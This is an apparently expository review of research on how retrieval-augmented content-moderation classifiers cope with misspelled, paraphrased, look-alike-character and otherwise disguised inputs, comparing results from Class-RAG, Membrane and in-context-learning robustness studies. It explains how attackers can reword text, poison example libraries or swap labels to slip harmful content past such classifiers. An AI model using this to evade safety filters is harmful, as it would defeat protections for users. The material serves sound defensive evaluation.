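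An accidental typo doesn't tend to move the text towards b, but an attacker who gets feedback can search for rewordings that do.

A change in retrieval order affects a classifier mainly when the two entries have different labels. If a and b are both disallowed posts, swapping them makes little difference. The most relevant gap is therefore between the nearest entries with the right label and the nearest entries with the wrong one.

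### What typos and paraphrases do to embedding search

Most measurements come from ordinary search engines, which match a question against a collection of passages. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (2021) reported that changes such as misspelling, paraphrasing and reordering the question made search systems 20% less effective on average.

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested how typos affect retrieval from MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages. They took questions averaging six words from Bing's search logs and gave each word a 20% chance of a typo. Their measure, MRR@10, is 100 if the right passage always comes first, 50 if it always comes second, and 0 if it never reaches the top ten. An embedding model of the time scored 28.1 on clean questions and 15.1 on misspelled ones. It scored 10.5 when typos fell only in phrases that the question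 shared with the right passage, typically names.

Newer embedding models, many of them built from large language models, handle typos better. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, misspelled one keyword per question in the same collection. Contriever, an older model, lost about 42% of its ranking quality, while three recent general-purpose models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE) lost 6% to 12%. Two other recent models, specialised for questions requiring reasoning, lost about 27%.

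Synonyms remained a problem for every model. On MS MARCO, replacing a single word with a synonym lowered retrieval performance by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing the whole question lowered it by 13% to 20%. Some of this drop reflects poor synonyms rather than poor retrieval, since one of the paper's examples changes "come out" to "arriving out". Question length also seems to matter. On another dataset, where questions averaged 17.6 words, paraphrasing lowered performance by only about 3%, possibly because a longer question has other words to match on. A short request to a music app would be closer in length to MS MARCO's six-word questions.

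*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) used a language model to paraphrase, expand, summarise or translate the texts at the time of each test, so that developers could not have trained on the exact wording. Across 11 embedding models and 19 English datasets, which covered classification and other tasks as well as search, scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or 4.6 points without the translations. An earlier benchmark, *PTEB* (2025), did the same with paraphrases alone.

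People rated how well 800 of the rewritten texts kept the original meaning, giving an average score of about 4 out of 5. For most types of rewriting, these ratings correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with how far the embedding moved. Embeddings often moved far even when people judged that the meaning had survived.

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether larger models help, probably because size helps more with typos than with rephrasing. Li and colleagues found that the loss from typos on one dataset fell from 17.4% for the smallest Qwen3 embedding model to 10.1% for the largest, but the gains for paraphrase were weaker and less consistent. Frank and Afli, whose rewordings did not include deliberate typos, found that the gap between original and reworded texts usually stayed at around five points as models grew. This explanation is tentative because both studies covered few model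 families.

Some models place all texts in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated texts have high cosine similarity. Li and colleagues compared seven models and found that those with more crowded embeddings were less robust to typos and synonyms, with correlations above 0.9 on MS MARCO. The stability condition may explain this, since crowded entries have smaller gaps between them. But when the researchers trained a small model to spread its embeddings out, cutting the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.14, it became no more robust overall. Spreading the embeddings out may have lengthened the shifts caused by rewording as much as it widened the gaps.

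An embedding should change little when a text is reworded but still change when its meaning does, because a small edit can turn a harmless text into a harmful one. Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested both requirements on long documents. They made some edits that kept the meaning, such as typos, and some that altered it, such as negation. A good similarity measure should rate the edits that kept the meaning as closest to the original, a summary as next closest, and the edits that altered the meaning as furthest away. Five commercial embedding models got the whole order right for between 1.1% and 31.9% of documents. BM25 got it right for 28.3%, and a simple count of character edits did best, at 33.3%. The test is severe, because a document with one negated sentence is still almost identical to the original while a summary is not. Even so, similarity scores were poor at distinguishing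 a change of wording from a change of meaning.

### Word search and embedding search compared

Fact-checkers have a problem much like that of a retrieval-augmented classifier, because they need to match reworded claims to a collection of claims they have already checked. In *When Claims Evolve*, Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o edit tweets in ways that fact-checkers see in practice, discarded edits that no longer fitted the same fact-check, and used the rest to search a collection of about 14,000 short fact-checked claims. The table shows the change in ranking quality compared with the unedited tweets, in points out of 100.

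| Edit | BM25 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | sentence-t5-large | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy typos and slang | −15.0 | −8.4 | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| All capitals | 0.0 | 0.0 | −9.9 | −0.6 |
| Single negation | +0.5 | +0.2 | −27.2 | −0.5 |
| All names replaced | −12.4 | −9.8 | −5.4 | −0.3 |
| Heavy rewrite by GPT-4o | −0.2 | +1.8 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | −5.0 | −8.5 | −3.2 | −0.9 |

Typos and changed names hurt BM25 most because they remove the words it matches. It lost almost nothing when GPT-4o rewrote the tweet, probably because a rewrite that keeps the claim also tends to keep its names and figures. The two smaller embedding models had different weaknesses. Sentence-t5-large handled typos fairly well but lost 27 points when a single "not" was added. Magomere and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to place contradictory sentences far apart.

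That sensitivity to negation is a fault in fact-checking, where a claim and its denial need the same fact-check. In moderation it could be an advantage, because a denial of an abusive statement may deserve the opposite label from the statement. The other models' smaller losses under negation therefore don't necessarily make them better suited to a safety classifier.

The performance of NV-Embed-v2, which is built from a seven-billion-parameter language model, barely changed under any of these edits. It was less steady when the library held full fact-check articles instead of short claims, losing 13 points when all the names changed. Such large differences between embedding models are presumably one reason Chen and colleagues found that the choice of embedding model affects Class-RAG's results.

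None of these edits adds a long fictional frame or translates the input. Frank and Afli found that changing the language was the most disruptive kind of rewriting on English data for eight of their eleven models, and that English-only models did worst. An operator who expects inputs in several languages therefore needs a multilingual embedding model, though even those lost accuracy in some of the translation tests.

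### The test on machine-written text

The best-known evidence that retrieval can withstand paraphrase comes from a different task, detecting machine-written text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) proposed that a company store everything its language model writes. To check a suspicious text, the company would search the store and flag the text if it closely matches an entry.

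They built a paraphrasing model that can vary both the wording and the order of the content, and applied it to answers of about 300 tokens. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written answers to the same questions. The table shows the share of answers written by the language model GPT2-XL that each method caught when the store held 3,000 of the model's answers. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words.

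| Detector | Original | Heavily reworded | Reworded and reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 71.1% | 55.8% |
| DetectGPT | 74.9% | 15.8% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI's classifier | 59.2% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| Embedding search | 100% | 95.6% | 87.7% |
| BM25 | 100% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

Word matching (BM25) and embedding search were both far more robust than the other detectors. Word matching did better than embedding search, even though the paraphraser had changed roughly 60% of the words. The remaining words in a 300-token text were evidently enough to identify its source. The embedding model simply averaged word representations, so the result does not show that BM25 would beat a current embedding model.

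The approach also held up when the store grew from one million to 15 million entries. The detection rate for paraphrased text fell from 98.3% to 97.3% in a collection based on books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. Short texts were a greater problem. BM25 caught fewer than 25% of paraphrases when it had only 20 tokens to search with, and detection levelled off only at around 50 tokens.

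In a later reply, *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues found that the search still caught almost every text after one paraphrase but fewer than 60% after five rounds of paraphrasing. Human raters gave 61% of a separate sample of fifth-round paraphrases one of the top two marks for preserved content. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), raises the question of whether the search missed a true paraphrase in such cases or the text no longer meant the same thing.

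The ratings suggest that both happened. Most texts still kept their content well after five rounds of paraphrasing, but the share with high ratings was below the 70% recorded after one round, so some meaning was lost.

### Why a stored original is easier to find

We should not expect similar detection rates from a safety classifier. In the test by Krishna and colleagues, the store contained the exact source of every machine-written text, so the original lay at distance zero from the right entry. If the next entry is 0.80 away, the stability condition holds for any shift smaller than 0.40, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.92 between the original and the paraphrase. In the earlier example, where the right entry was 0.60 away before any rewording, the limit was 0.10, or a similarity of 0.995.

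The same applies to a classifier that flags anything close enough to a known attack. Alanova and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.66, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.82. An attack already in the library must move at least that far to escape. A new attack whose nearest stored relative is 0.60 away may need to move only about 0.22, and one that starts more than 0.82 away escapes without any rewording.

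Although a company can store all of its own model's output, nobody can store every harmful request that people might invent. Prompts are also often much shorter than 300 tokens, which leaves fewer words to match.

The labels make the task harder still, because a harmful request's label may not apply to a new text that closely matches it. Krishna and colleagues needed only the match itself, since they were looking for close matches to stored machine-written text.

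### Making the retriever steadier

One remedy is to clean up the input before the search. The simplest version standardises features that carry little meaning, such as capital letters. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, one case-sensitive embedding model lost 35 points when the tweets were all in capitals, while models that ignore case lost nothing. A more extensive version has a language model rewrite each input in a standard form.

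Another remedy is to train the embedding model on noisy text. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas replaced about half the training questions with misspelled versions, and also trained the model to place each question close to its misspelled version and far from other questions. This raised the score on misspelled questions from 15.1 to 22.8 without lowering the score on clean ones. The score still fell to 17.6 when the typos were in distinctive phrases.

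Other researchers changed how the model represents words. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022) describes what was then the leading method for handling typos. It builds word representations from characters instead of fixed fragments and trains the model to treat a misspelled question like the clean version. In *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023) argued that aligning the two versions is not enough, and also trained the model to keep a misspelled question apart from its neighbours. In terms of the stability condition, alignment reduces the shift and separation from neighbours widens the gap. Their method outperformed existing ones on misspelled questions in every comparison.

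Magomere and colleagues compared several remedies on one small embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2. The table gives the model's ranking quality out of 100 on edited tweets and, in the last column, on unfamiliar claims from fact-checking organisations.

| Remedy | Typos | Names replaced | Nigerian Pidgin | Unfamiliar claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 66 | 65 | 53 |
| Training on pairs of original and edited tweets | 73 | 77 | 80 | 54 |
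| Rewriting the input with GPT-4o | 78 | 75 | 73 | 58 |
| Training on matched tweets and fact-checks | 77 | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Matched training and GPT-4o rewriting | 89 | 87 | 86 | 62 |
| NV-Embed-v2 with no remedy | 98 | 97 | 96 | 64 |

Every remedy helped, and combining two of them helped most. But training on noisy pairs improved results by 15 points on Pidgin and only one point on unfamiliar claims, so it mainly helped the model handle the kinds of edits it was trained on. NV-Embed-v2 did better than any repaired version of the small model, but it needed more storage and made searches slower. An operator who can accept those drawbacks should probably start with a stronger embedding model.

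Rewriting also carries a risk in moderation that it does not in fact-checking, because a language model may refuse to restate a harmful request or may make it milder, as one model did when Jian and colleagues asked it to rewrite harmful text. If the model makes the request milder, the search would return examples that match the milder version. A classifier could guard against this by searching with both the original and the rewritten text.

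Magomere and colleagues also tried reranking, in which a larger model re-sorts the 50 best matches. It raised the small model's score on heavily misspelled tweets by 23 points, but lowered NV-Embed-v2's scores on the collection of short claims. Reranking can't recover an example that the first search left out of the 50.

A retrieval system can also combine word search with embedding search. The claim-matching results suggest that the two would complement each other, since negation lowered sentence-t5-large's score by 27 points but didn't affect BM25, while typos hurt the embedding models less than BM25. However, those results come from testing each search separately, and heavy typos hurt both BM25 and the smaller embedding models.

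How the two lists are merged also affects which examples are retrieved. A common method gives each entry 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. An entry that comes first in one list and is missing from the other gets 1/61, or about 0.016, while an entry that comes tenth in both gets 2/70, or about 0.029. If only one search finds the right example for a disguised attack, this method can rank that example below mediocre ones that both searches found. Taking the top few entries from each list avoids this problem but lets in more misleading examples.

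## Do retrieved examples help with misspelled and disguised text?

Rewording an input can change which examples a classifier retrieves without changing its verdict, because the model that gives the verdict also sees the input itself. In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Meta made the first direct claim about verdicts, reporting in their Class-RAG paper that a classifier with retrieval handled garbled text better than a similar one without it. The advantage was modest on familiar topics and almost disappeared on new ones. It was large only when the library held examples from the same source as the test data.

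### How Class-RAG reaches a verdict

Chen and colleagues tested Class-RAG on prompts for image generators. They trained it on CoPro, a dataset from *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024). A language model generated CoPro's unsafe prompts around harmful concepts such as murder, then made a closely matched safe version of each by removing the concept and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. For example, "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed".

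To build the library, Chen and colleagues sorted the safe training prompts for each concept into seven clusters and kept the most central prompt from each. They did the same with the unsafe prompts. This produced 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe entries, each with a label, an embedding and a short explanation of the label written by a larger model, Llama-3-70b.

For each new prompt, the retriever returns the two nearest safe entries and the two nearest unsafe ones. The reader always gets two examples of each label, so it can't classify the prompt by counting labels and has to determine which examples the prompt resembles more.

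The reader is a version of Llama-3-8b that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on CoPro prompts, each paired with its four retrieved examples. It learned to give a verdict first, then cite the examples it had relied on and explain its reasoning. In use, it stops after the first word to save time, and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" is the score.

The main baseline was the same Llama-3-8b model, with the same training settings but no retrieved examples. It learned from labels and a list of seven categories of harm, without explanations. A difference between the two systems could therefore come from retrieval or from Class-RAG's extra training on explanations.

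### Eight kinds of garbling

Chen and colleagues used the software package AugLy to alter every test prompt in eight ways. They included safe prompts so that a classifier could not do well just by flagging garbled text. One test set used concepts that also appeared in training, and the other used CoPro's 145 held-out concepts. The table shows AUPRC for the baseline and for Class-RAG with its main embedding model, DRAGON RoBERTa. Half the prompts in CoPro are unsafe, so random ranking would score about 0.5.

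| Alteration | Familiar concepts, baseline | Familiar concepts, Class-RAG | New concepts, baseline | New concepts, Class-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, capitals, added punctuation or added spaces | 0.999–1.000 | 0.999–1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Inserted text | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.886 | 0.889 |
| Merged words | 0.905 | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.895 |
| Look-alike characters | 0.697 | 0.805 | 0.709 | 0.780 |
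| Typos | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.825 | 0.839 |
| Split words | 0.881 | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.874 |
| Average, including unaltered text | 0.908 | 0.938 | 0.915 | 0.920 |

On familiar concepts, look-alike characters and typos account for about two-thirds of Class-RAG's lead. On new concepts, the lead comes entirely from look-alike characters; without them, the baseline would be slightly ahead, at 0.940 to 0.937. Chen and colleagues give no margins of error, so a lead of 0.005 could easily be noise.

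The difference may arise because the library holds correctly spelled prompts about familiar concepts but not about new ones. For a familiar concept, the retriever can therefore show the reader a legible version of a disguised word.

The choice of embedding model mattered about as much as retrieval. Chen and colleagues also tried embeddings from WPIE, a small model that Meta had trained for content moderation. With these, Class-RAG averaged 0.912 on familiar concepts, barely above the baseline, and 0.901 on new ones, below the baseline. It did worse than the baseline on typos and split words even for familiar concepts. A weaker embedding model presumably moves a garbled text further relative to the gaps between library entries, which is the problem the stability condition describes, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the retrieved examples changed.

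WPIE can also classify text by itself. It scored only 0.563 on familiar concepts with added punctuation, but 0.980 with inserted text and 0.956 with merged words, better than Class-RAG on both. A small specialised model can therefore handle some alterations better than a larger model with retrieval.

The perfect scores on unaltered text suggest that the test was easier than real moderation. Some of CoPro's labels are odd. A prompt about a decorated knife passed down as a family heirloom is labeled "unsafe", and two nearly identical prompts about a surgeon with a scalpel have opposite labels. When Liu and colleagues asked a general-purpose language model to classify CoPro prompts, its answers matched the labels about 75% of the time. The models that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on CoPro had probably learned how its safe and unsafe prompts are usually worded, as well as what makes a prompt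 harmful. If so, the test partly measures how well the models can detect those wording patterns in garbled text.

### Adding examples from a new source

Chen and colleagues also tested Class-RAG on two datasets that the reader had not seen in training. One, I2P++, combines 4,703 image prompts from the I2P collection with about 25,000 photo captions from COCO, a standard image dataset. All the prompts count as unsafe and all the captions as safe. About 16% of the items are therefore unsafe, so random ranking would score about 0.16.

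The other dataset is Unsafe Diffusion (UD). *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists UD's harmful prompts as 500 from the anonymous forum 4chan, 404 from the AI-generated image website Lexica, and 30 from a template. These 934 prompts are about 65% of the 1,434 in the version Chen and colleagues used, so random ranking would score about 0.65.

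They clustered 30% of each dataset to produce 1,691 new library entries, then tested on the remaining 70% without retraining the reader. The averages below cover the unaltered text and all eight alterations.

| Classifier | I2P++, unaltered | I2P++, average | UD, unaltered | UD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WPIE | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.949 | 0.880 |
| Llama baseline | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.867 | 0.803 |
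| Class-RAG, CoPro library | 0.229 | 0.235 | 0.917 | 0.914 |
| Class-RAG, no examples | 0.377 | 0.303 | 0.959 | 0.932 |
| Class-RAG, CoPro library plus matching examples | 0.791 | 0.676 | 0.985 | 0.974 |

The paper's table lists the I2P++ average with matching examples as 0.912. This must be a misprint, because the nine scores it is meant to summarize average 0.676 and the text gives 0.677.

The rise from 0.229 to 0.791 on unaltered I2P++ text is the study's most impressive result, since it required only a change to the library. It is good evidence that new examples can adapt a classifier to new data, but weaker evidence that they make it more robust. With only the CoPro library, Class-RAG ranked I2P++ items little better than chance, so garbling the text could hardly lower its score. The average was higher with matching examples mostly because the classifier had become better at the task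 overall.

Garbling the text still lowered the I2P++ score sharply, even with the matching examples in place. Look-alike characters lowered it from 0.791 to 0.549, and added punctuation lowered it to 0.318. Punctuation had made no difference on CoPro, where the reader could evidently recognise the garbled prompts without examples. On I2P++ the reader depended on the examples, and the punctuation probably prevented the retriever from finding the right ones.

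The results without examples fit less well with the claim that retrieval adds robustness. On both datasets, the reader did better with no examples than with examples from CoPro. Without examples, it also did far better than the Llama baseline, averaging 0.303 against 0.141 on I2P++ and 0.932 against 0.803 on UD. Retrieval during the test can't explain that difference, because neither system used it. The training on explanations is one possible cause. Chen and colleagues did not test Class-RAG without examples on CoPro, so some or all of its 0.030 lead there could have the same cause.

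One of the paper's sample inputs shows why unsuitable examples might do harm. It is a harmless caption about a clock tower behind a building, broken up by stray spaces. The retriever returned two prompts about old men, one about a dancer at a festival, and one about a child twirling around, none of which helps judge whether the caption is safe. The explanation attached to one of the unsafe examples was an error message, apparently because the software had failed to generate a real explanation.

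### How many examples does it take?

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the relevance of the library's entries matters more than its size, although they conclude that performance scales with size. On I2P++, using the 7,050 CoPro entries was worse than using no entries, but adding 212 matching entries raised the average from 0.235 to 0.501. It then rose more slowly, to 0.554 with 425 matching entries, 0.577 with 850 and 0.676 with all 1,691. On UD, the first 212 entries provided three-quarters of the total gain.

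Adding examples did not raise the score for every kind of altered text at every step. On I2P++ prompts with added spaces, the score fell from 0.497 with 212 matching entries to 0.477 with 850, then rose to 0.601 with the full set. An operator who adds examples to counter one disguise should therefore check that the score for that disguise improves.

With the full library, the I2P++ average also rose with the number of examples given to the reader, from 0.632 with two examples to 0.676 with four, 0.715 with six and 0.721 with eight. Going from two to eight helped garbled text more than clean text. The score for split words rose from 0.516 to 0.724, while the score for unaltered prompts rose from 0.795 to 0.839. When a disguise makes the search less accurate, a longer list of results may be more likely to include a useful example. For look-alike characters, though, the score stopped improving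 after four examples. Each extra example also makes the input longer and increases the compute needed to run the classifier.

### Swapping the labels

To find out how closely the reader follows its examples, Chen and colleagues swapped every label in the CoPro library, removed the explanations and repeated the test on familiar concepts. The verdict changed for 99.49% of the safe prompts but only 12.29% of the unsafe ones. The false positive rate therefore rose from almost zero to over 99%, while recall fell only from 100% to 88%. (The counts in this test add up to 17,260 prompts, although the paper gives the size of the test set as 16,344.)

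Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 3's earlier safety training, which they think left it with a memory of unsafe content. A simpler possible explanation is that the reader flags a prompt whenever either the prompt or its closest example looks unsafe, which would also lead it to flag nearly everything after the swap. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The reader may have learned to copy labels during training. All the library entries came from the training prompts, and about one in nine training prompts was in the library. Chen and colleagues do not mention excluding a prompt's own entry from the search. If they didn't exclude it, the reader was often given the exact prompt it was judging with the correct label attached. Even when the prompt was not in the library, a near-copy often was.

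The reader's caution helps against an attacker who wants harmful text to retrieve examples labelled safe. In this test, the classifier let through only about one unsafe prompt in eight even when every label in the library was wrong. But this caution may also make it hard for operators to correct false alarms. If the music app from the first section kept blocking the song title "I Deserve to Bleed", adding the title to the library as a safe example might not be enough. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Class-RAG follows unsafe examples well but safe ones poorly, and list this as a problem for future work.

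Other retrieval systems can be made to allow content they would otherwise flag. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, built a hate-speech classifier that retrieves passages from a written policy instead of labelled examples. When they removed Trump voters from the policy's list of protected groups, the classifier accepted at least 341 of 354 attacks on them that broke the original policy. Such changes had side effects. For example, removing homeless people from the list lowered the share of attacks on Trump voters that the classifier caught from 94% to 85%. The two tests are not equivalent, because an explicit rule is easier to follow than four examples whose labels contradict their content. The paper's main results do not report misspelled text separately.

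### Style or harm?

The large gain on I2P++ may have little to do with recognising harm. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, collected the I2P prompts by searching Lexica with 26 keywords and phrases and taking the prompts behind the resulting images. Many of the prompts look innocent. Perspective rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, although the image generator Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time. Perspective's figure probably understates how much harm is visible in the text, since *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) found that the prompt filter of Midjourney, another image generator, would have blocked 34% of the prompts.

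However, every unsafe item in I2P++ is a prompt for an image generator, and every safe item is a caption for a photograph. Once the library contains both, the reader model can classify a new item by which kind it more closely resembles, regardless of whether it is harmful. COCO also has about five captions for each photograph. If Chen and colleagues split the dataset by caption, which seems likely, many test captions would have had near-paraphrases among the items used to build the library.

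Two results support the idea that the scores partly reflect style. Putting the text in capitals raised Class-RAG's I2P++ score from 0.791 to 0.843, although capitalization doesn't change how harmful a text is. Liu and colleagues also ranked I2P++ items by how close their embeddings were to a list of harmful concepts. With one standard embedding model, the AUROC was 0.299, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Harmless captions usually ranked closer to the harmful concepts than unsafe prompts did, so the ranking must have depended on something other than harm.

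UD is less open to this objection. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) reports that UD's 4chan prompts include only posts whose sentence structure matched COCO captions. Matching examples still raised the average on UD from 0.932 with no examples to 0.974. This gain may be a better guide to what retrieval contributes, although the high starting score left little room for improvement.

### What the comparison left out

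Chen and colleagues gave Class-RAG 1,691 labelled examples from the new datasets but did not train the baseline on them, so their comparison doesn't show whether retrieval was a better way of using those examples. Training the baseline on them would have taken little compute, since the original training took less than 3.5 GPU hours. Editing a library is still quicker than retraining and redeploying a model, but both require someone to collect and label the examples.

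The baseline also had no training on garbled text. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model trained on data that included typos, character noise, letters replaced by look-alike symbols, paraphrases and reordered sentences. A baseline trained this way might have closed the gap on look-alike characters and typos, where Class-RAG had its clearest lead.

Chen and colleagues ran a static test, although they describe their alterations as adversarial attacks. AugLy applied the alterations without targeting the words that mattered most. A real attacker would choose the most damaging alteration instead of using all eight equally. Class-RAG looks better by that standard, because look-alike characters did the most damage on CoPro and its lead was largest against them, at 0.108 on familiar concepts and 0.071 on new ones. But an attacker could also combine alterations or keep trying until one worked.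 The study does not test either approach, or paraphrase, translation or fictional framing.

Except in the label-swapping test, Chen and colleagues give no false positive rates or recall at a fixed threshold, the figures an operator would most want to know. AUPRC measures only ranking, so Class-RAG might have let through more garbled prompts than one would expect from its scores.

### Later systems

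*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested twelve language models without retrieval as moderators of Chinese text and found that disguising the characters lowered their accuracy by about six percentage points on average.

Developers still build retrieval-augmented classifiers, often for reasons other than robustness. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used retrieved examples to start enforcing rules against new kinds of violation within days. *RAG-Safe* describes a moderation system that uses retrieval to catch as much harmful content as possible, but a classifier without retrieval behaved similarly. The paper lists adversarial robustness among the system's limitations.

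Guo and colleagues at Apple addressed one of the gaps in Meta's study by adding character changes and reordered words during training. They altered both the inputs and the retrieved examples so that the reader model would learn to handle noise in both.

*Membrane* provides a more direct test of retrieval against disguised text. Each entry in its library describes when to block a type of request and which similar requests to allow. The researchers applied a character-level disguise to 320 harmful prompts. The chatbot answered none of them when protected by Membrane, 7.8% with GuardReasoner, 35.3% with WildGuard and 45.0% with Llama Guard 3. The other three classifiers don't use retrieval. The chatbot also refused fewer harmless prompts with Membrane (3.8%) than with GuardReasoner (6.9%).

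However, Membrane's library included lessons from examples of the same disguise. When the researchers built a library from five other attacks instead, the chatbot answered 15.0% of the disguised prompts, about twice as many as with GuardReasoner. That library was also smaller, which may account for part of the difference.

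## Do retrieved examples beat randomly chosen ones under attack?

The Meta study could not isolate the effect of retrieval because Class-RAG and its baseline also differed in training. Yu, He and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*. They gave the same language model labelled examples in its prompt, without training it on the task, and varied how they chose the examples. On average, retrieved examples made the model slightly harder to fool with reworded inputs, but the benefit depended heavily on the task and the retriever.

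None of the six tasks concerned safety. In SST-2, MR and CR, the model judged whether a film or product review was positive or negative. In RTE and MNLI, it judged whether one text supported another, and in TREC, it sorted questions by the kind of answer they called for. The main model was LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023.

### Three ways to use the examples

The simplest method put eight randomly chosen training examples in the prompt. The second used a retriever to find the eight most similar to each input. Yu and colleagues tried three retrievers: BM25, which matches words, and two embedding models, SBERT and Instructor.

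The third method, nearest-neighbour prompting, mixes the model's own prediction with a vote. The model first processes each stored example and produces a probability for every possible next word. The system stores this list of probabilities with the example's label, then looks for the stored lists closest to the one that the new input produces. Its measure of distance between a new list p and a stored list q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the lists are identical:

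D(p, q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all words v

The score for a label y is then

score(y) = (1 − α) · P(y | x) + α · (share of the m nearest neighbours with label y)

P(y | x) is the model's own probability for the label. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.2 and m to half the number of examples, so four neighbours vote when there are eight.

If the model gives a review a 0.6 probability of being positive but all four neighbours are negative, the positive label scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the negative label scores 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52, so the final prediction is negative. In a task with two labels, even a unanimous vote can overrule the model only when its confidence is below 62.5%, so the vote can't correct the model when an attack makes it wrong with higher confidence. The vote is also not very independent of the model, because a rewording that misleads the model will probably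 change which neighbours it retrieves.

### Seven attacks on three targets

The attacks targeted the input, the examples in the prompt or the store from which the examples came:

- Three attacks reworded the input. One relied mainly on typos, one replaced words with close synonyms, and one used replacements that another language model considered plausible in context.
- Three attacks changed the examples. One altered up to 15% of their wording, one changed their labels, and one changed labels while keeping the number of each label the same.
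- One attack replaced half the examples in the store with unrelated news text.

The attacks on inputs and examples adapted to the model's responses, which makes this a harder test than Meta's. People still labelled 82% to 87% of a sample of 100 reworded RTE items correctly, so the rewording had mostly kept the meaning.

Yu and colleagues define attack success rate as

(accuracy on unaltered text − accuracy under attack) / accuracy on unaltered text

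If accuracy falls from 80% to 40%, the attack success rate is 50%. For a safety classifier, this rate would count both harmful texts the attacker got past the classifier and harmless texts the attacker got flagged, although most attackers want only the first.

### A small average advantage

The table shows attack success rates with eight examples, averaged over the six tasks. Lower figures are better for the defender.

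| Method | Input reworded (average of three attacks) | Examples reworded | Labels changed | Labels changed, balance kept | Store diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 59.0% | 24.1% | 88.8% | 59.8% | 4.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour prompting | 56.6% | 77.2% | 65.2% | 61.4% | 6.1% |
| Retrieved, BM25 | 54.9% | 27.7% | 90.6% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Retrieved, SBERT | 54.9% | 31.5% | 91.2% | 54.6% | 6.4% |
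| Retrieved, Instructor | 54.1% | 31.3% | 88.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% |

In the study's main result, the best retriever, Instructor, lowered the success rate of attacks on inputs by 4.87 percentage points compared with random examples. The other two retrievers lowered it by about 4 points. The model classified 33% of attacked inputs correctly with random examples and 39% with Instructor. An attacker who could adapt still succeeded most of the time.

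Yu and colleagues' other main finding is that retrieval raised attack success by about 2% when the attack targeted the examples, but the averages in their table suggest a smaller and less consistent effect. Across the three attacks on examples, the rate rose by 1.5 points with SBERT and 1.3 with Instructor, and fell slightly with BM25. Retrieval was clearly worse, by 4 to 7 points, only when the attacker reworded the examples. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model relies too much on examples that resemble the input. Unrestricted label changes were very effective with or without retrieval, but they require control over the examples, which someone who only submits text to a classifier does not normally have.

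Nearest-neighbour prompting was by far the most vulnerable to reworded examples. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the neighbours' stored lists, which change when the neighbours are reworded. However, the neighbours' vote has a weight of only 0.2. Another possible cause is that this method puts only one example per label in the prompt, so each altered example has more influence.

### Different tasks, different winners

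The average hides large differences between tasks. The next table gives the results for SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and RTE, in which the model reads a longer passage and judges whether a statement about it is true. Attack success is the average over the three attacks on inputs.

| Method | SST-2, unaltered accuracy | SST-2, attack success | RTE, unaltered accuracy | RTE, attack success |
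|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 92.7% | 49.8% | 73.0% | 85.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour prompting | 92.0% | 49.4% | 70.5% | 88.8% |
| Retrieved, BM25 | 94.6% | 48.9% | 71.5% | 74.1% |
| Retrieved, SBERT | 95.2% | 40.8% | 72.2% | 88.2% |
| Retrieved, Instructor | 94.8% | 43.2% | 73.3% | 82.5% |

SBERT was the best retriever on SST-2 but did worse than random examples on RTE. BM25 barely helped on SST-2 but was the best on RTE. One possible reason is that the paper's sample RTE attacks change only the short statement and leave the long passage intact, so BM25, which matches words, could still find examples about the same passage. Someone trying to get past a safety classifier, though, can reword the whole text.

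The results also depend on the number of examples. With eight examples, SBERT and Instructor cut the synonym attack's success rate on SST-2 from 44% to 33%. With four or sixteen, neither beat random examples by as much as 4 points. On RTE, BM25's advantage over random examples grew from 11 points with eight examples to 32 with sixteen, although its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 71% to 64%.

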